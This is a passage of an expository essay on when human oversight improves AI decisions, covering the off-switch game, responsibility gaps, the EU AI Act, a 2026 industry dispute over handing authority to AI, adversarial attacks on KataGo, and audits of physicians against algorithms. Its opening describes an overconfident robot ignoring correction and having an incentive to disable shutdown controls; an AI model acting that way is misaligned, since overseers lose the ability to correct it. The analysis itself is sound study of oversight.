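The robot that clears desks on Fridays has no uncertainty that would lead it to ask. The off-switch game has the same weakness, because the robot calculates the gain from deferring using its own beliefs. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the staff wanting their desks cleared, when the true probability is still 60%, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. Under the true probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5.

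A robot that badly needs correction may therefore see no reason to accept it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent "will be difficult to correct". The same is true if the agent is wrong about the dynamics instead of the goal, because it has no reason to consult anyone about a probability it believes it already knows.

A person can help if she can recognise the mistake. Some mistakes are obvious from a single decision, such as a car failing to brake for a white truck. She doesn't need to understand the car's software to see this, because she knows what a truck looks like in bright light.

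Other mistakes show up only over many decisions. Suppose an agent believes that an action succeeds 60% of the time when the true figure is 40%. Ten attempts will produce about four successes, but an action with a 60% success rate would produce four or fewer about 17% of the time, so the overseer can't conclude much. After 100 attempts, about 40 successes would be very strong evidence of an error. A program can count successes as well as a person can, so this kind of check is not a reason to keep a human in the loop.

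Rare accidents are even harder to learn from. If an agent believes that one decision in 10,000 causes an accident when the true rate is one in 1,000, an overseer who watches 100 decisions has a 90% chance of seeing no accident.

An overseer will also miss any mistake she shares with the agent. In the clinic described earlier, the records made the worse of two treatments look better. An overseer who checked the software's choice against those records would approve it. To catch the mistake, she would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a randomised trial, and the hospital should then give that evidence to the software too.

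A person can add a second model of the world, ideally one with different mistakes. This is a weaker guarantee than the theorems about hidden facts provide. The theorems establish when advice has value to an agent that knows how to interpret it, but nobody can list in advance the errors in a model that everyone believes to be correct.

### Advice and authority

An overconfident agent may ignore good advice, so a person who is there to catch its errors needs the authority to stop it. The hidden-state argument doesn't require the person to have that authority. An agent that always does the opposite of what its adviser says makes full use of her advice but gives her no control. The hospital's software, for example, gains as much as it can from its physician but never carries out a treatment she intends.

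The off-switch example shows how much advice and authority can differ. In the table below, a binding verdict always takes effect, while a robot that receives the verdict as advice can follow, ignore or reverse it. The robot knows how often the judge is wrong.

| How often the judge is wrong | Robot acts at once | Verdict is binding | Verdict is advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
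| 40% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 100% | 2 | −4 | 6 |

The last column assumes that the robot knows the judge's error rate. Under that assumption, advice is never worse than a binding verdict here, which seems to be an argument against giving anyone authority. If the robot instead wrongly believes that a perfect judge is always wrong, it reverses her verdicts and gets −4, while a binding verdict would still be worth 6.

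The error rate is especially hard to learn when the goal itself is in doubt. A hospital can check a physician's choices against her patients' health, but if the question is what the staff want, their own statements are much of the evidence. Programming a robot to always reverse those statements would assume that it can identify the staff's wishes better than they can, and there might be no outcome to check that assumption against. This is a good reason to require an agent to follow what people say about their own goals, even though it need not follow their predictions about slot machines.

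Legal authority over a machine is also useless if the machine can bypass it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill described in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), would require developers to maintain ways to suspend or shut down AI systems in an emergency. The off-switch game suggests that developers would also have to ensure the system has no incentive to disable these controls.

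### Who answers for the decision

Some people would keep a human in the loop even if she never improved a decision, because someone must be responsible for each decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made an influential version of this argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold a maker or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning in use may do things that neither could have foreseen. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

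Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon kills surrendering soldiers, people might blame its programmers, the officer who sent it, or the weapon itself. But the programmers may have warned that it could choose badly, the officer did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he thinks using these weapons would be wrong.

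One reply is that the law can make a company pay for the damage its product does even if no one is proved to be at fault. This would compensate the victims, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a wrongful death calls for blame. Another reply is that the officer chose to release a weapon she knew was unpredictable, and is responsible for taking that risk. If so, people can be responsible for a system without approving its individual decisions.

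Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven develop a similar idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their moral responsibility for what it does. A system that runs by itself could meet both conditions, whereas a person who presses a button without understanding the system doesn't satisfy the second.

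On this view, the hospital could have meaningful control over software that reverses a physician's choices. The software serves the hospital's aim of keeping patients healthy, and whoever decided to install it may understand how it works. The physician doesn't have that control, and it would be unfair to blame her when a reversal goes wrong.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in an automated system can unfairly absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account of the 2009 Air France 447 crash, the autopilot disconnected and left control to pilots who had little time to understand the problem, and much of the blame then fell on them. Keeping a human in the loop can therefore close the responsibility gap by holding the wrong person responsible.

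Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. He argues that people cannot do most of what the policies require, a claim that depends on evidence from deployed systems. If he is right, the policies fail and also do harm, because a nominal overseer makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and harder to hold the agency responsible. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

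Elish and Green don't refute the claim that somebody must be responsible, but their arguments suggest that it should be someone with enough knowledge, time and power to change the outcome. That person may be the head of the agency rather than the official at the screen.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

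The European Commission's *Article 14* says the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and to monitor it for faults. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that they must be able to stop the system or override its decisions. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes some exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

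These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed their start for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028.

Article 14 gives overseers authority as well as information, so it goes beyond a right to advise. Green's objection still applies, since overseers who are aware of automation bias may still be unable to resist it. A specialist quoted by IAPP complains that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea".

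### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should keep. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that refusing to do so is irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at preventing disasters or curing diseases. Supporters cite self-driving cars, which they think should largely replace human drivers once statistics show they are safer. This argument resembles the off-switch calculation, in which a robot should stop deferring to a judge who errs more often than it does.

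Mills quotes remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, though society would need time to adapt. But he has also said people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would decide better.

Executives at other companies rejected the idea of a handover. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." According to Giella, he also criticised the "lazy thinking" that treats superintelligence as inevitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

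Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, calls the expectation that AI will take control a "silent consensus" in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", though he doesn't claim that everyone welcomes it. He published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

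Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei wrote that gains in efficiency or security never justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI, the words Altman had used about a gradual handover.

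Amodei distinguished governance from tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He has a mixed view of autonomy in those tasks, though he thinks more of it is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He would consider limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds more powerful AI with too little supervision. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

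Not everyone accepted the reply. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

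Amodei's remark about safety-critical cases fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to fit. It describes an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He offered this as one possible future and said the systems' judgement could derive from human values. But distributing a society's resources is much closer to governing than to driving. Accident statistics can show whether a car drives better than a person, but not who should have the authority to decide what people deserve.

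## Tests in games and planning problems where everything is known

The rules of a board game define winning, so there is little to dispute about the goal. A chess or Go program also has all the rules and the position of every piece, so with unlimited computation it would gain nothing from human advice. Since every program's computation is limited, games and planning puzzles test whether advice can make up for that limit, and for how long.

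Tests where everything is known can't establish whether the hospital still needs its physician. A faster computer may replace a grandmaster's judgement of a position, but it won't give software information it lacks, such as a patient's mood.

### Why knowing the rules is not enough

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure of about 10^172 possible positions in Go and calls optimal play intractable. In principle, a program could find perfect play by working backwards from every possible finished game, but a computer that checked a billion billion positions a second would need about 10^154 seconds to get through them all. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

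Programs instead look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who is winning in the positions they reach. If a chess player has 30 legal moves each turn, there are 30^6, or 729 million, ways to play the next six turns. If an adviser could cut the choice to three moves a turn, the program could look 18 turns ahead by searching only 3^18, or about 387 million, sequences. This advice is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually points the search in the right direction but can leave out the best move. If each shortlist includes the best move 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 18 shortlists do so only about 40% of the time.

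Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, trace this trade-off to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 distinguished programs that search all moves fairly evenly from programs that follow only promising moves. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines*, the computer chess pioneer Ken Thompson used to joke that no amount of chess knowledge would make up for searching one move less deeply.

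A grandmaster's feel for a position comes from studying and playing thousands of games. It is a summary of earlier computation, which a program could repeat if it had the time. Let W(B) be the best result a program can expect with a computing budget B, and let W_h(B) be the best it can expect with the same budget and the human's advice. The value of advice is then

W_h(B) − W(B).

This value is zero with an unlimited budget. We can't tell from theory how quickly it falls in a particular game as the budget grows, so we need to look at what happened in practice.

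### Freestyle chess

In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. Freestyle tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. The largest were eight online events between 2005 and 2008. In a mixed team, known as a centaur, the engine advised and the human usually made the final decision, which reverses the roles in the hospital example.

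Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event. They had US ratings of only 1685 and 1398, but used three computers to beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). The Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with up to 32 processors, went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005).

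Later events reflected less well on the humans. A team "driven by the program Hydra" won the second event, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In the qualifier for the sixth, a 32-processor computer running the engine Rybka came first without human help, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It finished only sixth in the final. Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, won the final with his wife Iweta, an International Master, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

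These stories show that mixed teams could beat very strong machines, but they don't isolate what the people added. The teams differed in hardware, software and the number of engines they ran. Luck also has a large effect on results when there are only a few knockout games.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines alone from the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but slightly less than their share of the performances with the smallest average errors. Many of the engine performances with small errors came from a series of matches with slower time limits than the freestyle events, so the extra time may have helped the engines.

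The comparison suggests that freestyle teams were at least competitive with the engines of their day. It doesn't show that human chess judgement was responsible, since a team that ran several engines and chose the move most of them ranked first might also agree with Stockfish more often.

The people's main skill may have been managing the engines. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who played in one of the 2006 events, reported that few of the highest-rated players beat those who, like him, specialized in computer-assisted chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch later compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no correspondence between the two. If the skill is mainly knowing when to trust which engine, a program might learn it too.

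### A simulated team

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested this idea with two chess programs. Maia learned from human games and imitates a strong amateur. Leela learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a third program, the manager, picked one of them. The team played 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½:

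| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 0.478 to 0.501 |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's own results | 0.544 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 0.799 |
| The strong engine playing its own moves | 0.942 |

The trained manager beat the better member of the team by 0.144 points a game. It saw only the position, not the two suggested moves, so it had to learn which kinds of position suited each partner. The strong engine was a worse manager even though it was far better at chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when its weaker partners would.

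The engine in the last row of the table, which scored 0.942, searched 15 turns ahead, while Maia and Leela did not search at all. Someone with that engine would do much better letting it play than using it to choose between Maia and Leela. Human-like advice helped here because the experiment kept the team's own computation very low.

The benefit also shrank as the machine improved. When Shoresh and Loewenstein paired Maia with a somewhat stronger version of Leela, the trained manager still produced a small gain over Leela alone. With the two strongest versions, neither manager improved on Leela alone. The simulating manager still found positions in which Maia's move was better, but these were rare, and it had the unfair advantage of being able to predict the opponent's replies.

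### Does a human partner still help a chess engine?

A human who can override a much stronger engine has many chances to do harm and few to help. Suppose the engine has the better move in 95 out of 100 disagreements, and the human can tell whose move is better 90% of the time. She will pick the better move in 90 of the 100 cases, so the team would do better if she never interfered. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel". They think people can still add something by choosing and configuring the engines.

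Correspondence chess is the closest thing to a continuing test of whether people still add anything to engines. The Spectator explains that players may use engines freely and think about a move for days. Very many games end in draws. In an anecdotal account in the US Chess forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, one player recalled a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. The player also argued, without citing other evidence, that people benefit more than engines from extra hours of thought, so they may still contribute at this slow pace.

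More recently, seven players played in the final of a correspondence World Cup in Chess 960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings help little. The final ended in June 2026 after almost four years. According to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026), the organisers needed an extra tie-break based on who had the lower rating.

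Draws are weak evidence that human partners no longer help. If both players have excellent engines and perfect play leads to a draw, even a brilliant human partner can't improve the result against a sound opponent. The draws suggest that differences between human partners now rarely decide games, but draws would be about as common if every partner were slightly useful as if every partner were useless. Engine tournaments have a similar problem, which the Top Chess Engine Championship addresses by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions.

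Correspondence players can contribute knowledge of their opponents. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards says he chose an opening for a World Final game partly because his opponent had previously handled it inaccurately. Everyone knows the rules and the position, but neither includes an opponent's weaknesses. An engine that assumes the best reply at every turn doesn't use this information, although a program with the opponent's old games could learn it.

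The direct test would pit a current engine against the same engine with a human partner, on equal hardware and from positions that don't lead straight to a draw. Researchers have largely neglected such comparisons. Of the 84 recent groups of chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed, only seven assessed whether people and machines complement each other, and none of the 28 involving language models did. In 2026, a human most likely adds little or nothing to a top engine's choice of move in ordinary positions. This conclusion rests more on the gap in strength and the decline in the simulation than on any direct measurement.

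### Go without human teachers

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. It had started by learning from human games, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

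That score exaggerates the harm done by human examples, because the two programs also differed in design. Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a network of the new design on human games. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours of training on Google's hardware. Nobody advised either program during a game, so this tested human teaching only, but the result shows how quickly computation can replace what people have learned over centuries.

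Self-taught programs still missed some things that people find easy. ELF OpenGo, for example, often mishandled ladders, a pattern novices learn early, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

### The ring that KataGo could not see

In 2022, Wang and colleagues exposed a more serious weakness by training a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

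The adversary won 97% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human in normal play. The adversary still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search reduced KataGo's losses only slowly because its faulty evaluation of rings also guided the search.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert Go player, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose.

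This is the best evidence that human advice can still help a superhuman program in a fully known game. A person who understood rings could have spotted the danger in positions where a thousandfold increase in search often failed to save KataGo. But such advice would help much less in ordinary games, where nobody is trying to create these positions. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but it took another program to find the attack. And because KataGo rated its win as almost certain, a rule to consult a person only when the program's confidence was low would not have applied.

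### How far the defences worked

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. This soon stopped the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against a defended network that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. New attacks based on rings beat all three defences. The table also includes a result from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, for the December 2023 network:

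| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

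The attacks received different amounts of training, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. For instance, the May 2024 network faced a newer attacker than the December 2023 network did.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. People also struggle to carry out some of the newer attacks precisely enough when KataGo searches more. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one attack takes few resources, but that KataGo doesn't learn the general idea. A novice who has been told about rings can handle all the variations.

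In normal play, KataGo remains far stronger than people. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in each game. The handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He won mainly by avoiding fights and protecting his lead, so his win doesn't suggest that he could have improved KataGo's moves.

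### People who guide a search

Many planning problems have the same structure as these games, but without an opponent. A delivery company may know every address and driving time and still be unable to compare all possible routes. Programs often use local search, which starts with a complete plan, makes a small change, and keeps the change if it improves the plan. The search can get stuck when every small change makes the plan worse. Tabu search temporarily forbids the program to reverse recent changes, so it has to explore further.

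Gunnar Klau, Neal Lesh, Joe Marks and Michael Mitzenmacher built tools that let people steer such searches on a screen. A dispatcher who notices two vans crossing the same district, for example, could tell the program to work on those routes first. *Human-Guided Tabu Search* (2002) describes a version for tabu search. User experiments on four kinds of problem confirmed that human guidance can improve its results. Guidance was not a substitute for a good algorithm, since people did better guiding tabu search than guiding a simpler program that tried every option within a limited range.

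The project later grew to eight applications, which *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) surveys. The experiments are evidence that people can see useful patterns that a search program has missed in a plan. They don't show that a person would still help today, because computers and algorithms have both improved.

A useful measure of such guidance is how long the unguided program would need to find an equally good plan. Suppose ten minutes of guided search match 100 minutes of unguided search. The guidance then saves 90 minutes of computing, which may be worth ten minutes of a dispatcher's time. On a computer 100 times faster, the unguided program would need only one minute, which would give the dispatcher little time to guide the search.

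Some advice saves far more than that. Go players study life-and-death problems, in which they work out whether a group of stones can survive. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* explains that players can see which part of the board matters, and that marking this area for a program takes Go knowledge and human intervention. Suppose the board has 340 empty points, but only 20 of them matter. The next six stones can be placed in about 1.5 quadrillion ways on the whole board, but in only about 28 million ways in the marked area.

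The advice has cut the work by a factor of about 50 million. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take half a century to make up the difference. A program that learned to mark the area by itself would make the human's help unnecessary much sooner.

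## What records of past human decisions show

Unlike a Go program, which has access to the whole board, hospital software has only what somebody has entered in the patient's record. The theorem on human-only information shows that a person's advice is useful only if it reflects information the software lacks. The theorem doesn't establish whether physicians, judges and managers have such information, or whether their decisions reflect it more than mood and habit. Records of their decisions and the outcomes give a partial answer.

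### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl raised the question in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. A clinician who knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account, can safely predict that he will stay at home.

Even so, Meehl was wary of letting clinicians overrule formulas. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that a broken leg is easy to verify and nearly conclusive, and that Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely have evidence that clear.

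Unnecessary overrides can do more harm than catching the real broken legs does good. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. It is wrong about all ten people with broken legs and right about 80% of the rest. A clinician who corrects only those ten cases gets ten more answers right than the formula. If she also overrides it in 100 ordinary cases, on uninformative hunches, she corrects 20 errors and introduces 80. Overall, she then gets 50 fewer answers right than the formula.

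Later studies mostly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, compared clinicians with "mechanical" prediction, which combines the data by a fixed rule. Across studies of human health and behaviour, mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the number of studies at 136 and wrote that at most 5% of them favoured the clinicians, so when the formula wasn't clearly better, the two were usually about equally accurate.

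These comparisons show that a clinician is a poor replacement for a formula, but not that her advice would be of little use to someone using one. She could predict less accurately than the formula in every comparison and still notice every case where an unusual fact, such as a broken leg, makes its prediction wrong.

### Swapping the decisions about similar patients

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such knowledge. It starts with an invented example in which the outcome is Y = X + U + noise. The algorithm uses only X. The expert sees both X and U, but reacts only to whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise. The algorithm may predict Y much better than she does because it uses the exact value of X. Her prediction still contains some information about U, so it could improve the predictions of software that already has X.

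The test asks whether the expert's judgement, Ŷ, says anything about the outcome once X is known. If it doesn't, then

P(Y | X, Ŷ) = P(Y | X).

Under that assumption, two past cases with the same X are interchangeable, and swapping the expert's judgements about them should not systematically change her accuracy. The researchers pair up matching cases, toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the judgements, and count the errors, repeating this 1,000 times. If the scrambled judgements almost never do as well as the real ones, the expert must know something that X leaves out.

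Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency rooms with bleeding in the digestive tract, where physicians had to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine characteristics, such as pulse, blood pressure and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted an outcome as adverse if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

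The smallest test used 100 pairs of patients who matched on all nine characteristics. In 94 pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions between the two patients didn't change the number of errors, because the patients had the same outcome or the physicians had made the same decision about both. In the other six, only one patient had an adverse outcome and the physicians admitted only one patient. They admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome in five of these pairs and the other patient in the sixth.

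If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine characteristics, they would have a 50% chance of getting each of these six pairs right. The chance of getting all six right would be 1/64, and the chance of getting exactly five right would be 6/64. The test counts a tie as half, so the chance of doing as well as the physicians did is 1/64 + 3/64, or about 6%. The published simulation gives 6.1%. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the physicians knew something more. With 1,000 matching pairs, the swap mattered in 44, and the physicians were right in 42. None of the 1,000 scrambled versions did as well.

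So the physicians' decisions contained information that the score lacks, yet simple cut-offs on the score made more correct decisions overall:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
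| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The share of correct decisions is a poor measure here because it gives a needless night in hospital the same weight as sending home someone who then dies. At the cut-off with the most correct decisions, 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome would be sent home.

The audit should be read with caution because admission may affect the recorded outcome. A specialist may treat a bleed in an admitted patient that would have stopped by itself at home, which would make the physicians look better informed than they were. Alur and colleagues reply that this is less of a problem because a different doctor usually decides on treatment and the hospitals recorded readmissions. But they accept that their method doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes.

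The result also applies only to algorithms limited to the nine characteristics. The physicians may have asked whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score. If that was the only extra information they had, the hospital could add the question to its form, and an algorithm given the answer could replace their judgment.

### Asking only where the software can't tell cases apart

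Exact matches are rare when the data include many measurements or an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that are alike for practical purposes. They choose a class of algorithms, F, and call a group S indistinguishable if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every f in F.

The covariance measures how much an algorithm's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. Within such a group, none of the algorithms can usefully separate high-risk from low-risk cases, but a person might.

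The software then fits a straight line in each group to predict the outcome from the person's judgement. Compared with any algorithm in F, this lowers the mean squared error by at least

4 · Cov(Y, Ŷ | X in S)² − 2α.

In the proof, fitting the line removes Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ) from the variance of the outcome. The variance of a judgement between 0 and 1 is at most ¼, which gives the factor of 4. An algorithm from F can remove at most 2α from the variance of the outcome. In a group where the person's judgement doesn't vary with the outcome, the line is flat, so the software's prediction doesn't depend on her judgement.

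*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the emergency-room data. It sorted the patients into seven groups that no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could usefully split further. Adding the physicians' decisions reduced the mean squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

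Another type of rule decides, for each group of patients, whether to admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the choice to the physician. One such rule consults the physician for only one group, which automates 86% of decisions. It needlessly admits 53.6% of patients without adverse outcomes (physicians alone admit 77.0%), but it also admits only 97.4% of patients with adverse outcomes (physicians alone admit 99.7%). Clinical guidelines recommend admitting at least 99% of the patients with adverse outcomes, so a hospital probably couldn't use this rule.

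It isn't clear that the physicians contributed much to this rule. Without any physician, admitting everyone with a score above 2 catches 97% of adverse outcomes in the full data and needlessly admits 57% of patients who had none. The researchers also picked the most promising of 2,187 possible rules using the same 724 patients on whom they report the results, which tends to overstate how well the chosen rules perform.

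In another data set, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. Algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, and the best-trained participants were right 67.3% of the time. But people's guesses still helped to predict success among photographs that the algorithm rated alike.

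Medical images gave a more striking result. Alur, Raghavan and Shah compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average. But in 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, every algorithm reported a collapsed lung, while the radiologists correctly cleared some of the patients. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 had the condition and 42 did not:

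| Who decides | Sick patients identified (of 106) | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight algorithms | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

All three radiologists beat every algorithm on this group of patients by the measure Alur and colleagues use, a type of correlation. But compared with calling everyone in the group sick, following a radiologist gives either one more correct answer or nine fewer, depending on the radiologist. Of the 35 patients the first radiologist cleared, 17 had a collapsed lung. If missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm, the hospital should disregard all three radiologists and treat everyone in the group as sick.

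The X-ray study also provides little evidence about facts hidden from the algorithms, because the radiologists saw the same images. The radiologists contributed a skill that these eight programs lacked, and a better program might acquire it. The "true" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so sharing the profession's habits, including its mistakes, would count as knowledge. But a physician who has met the patient knows more than the image shows, which is why Alur and colleagues regard the result as a minimum.

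### Information that changes no decision

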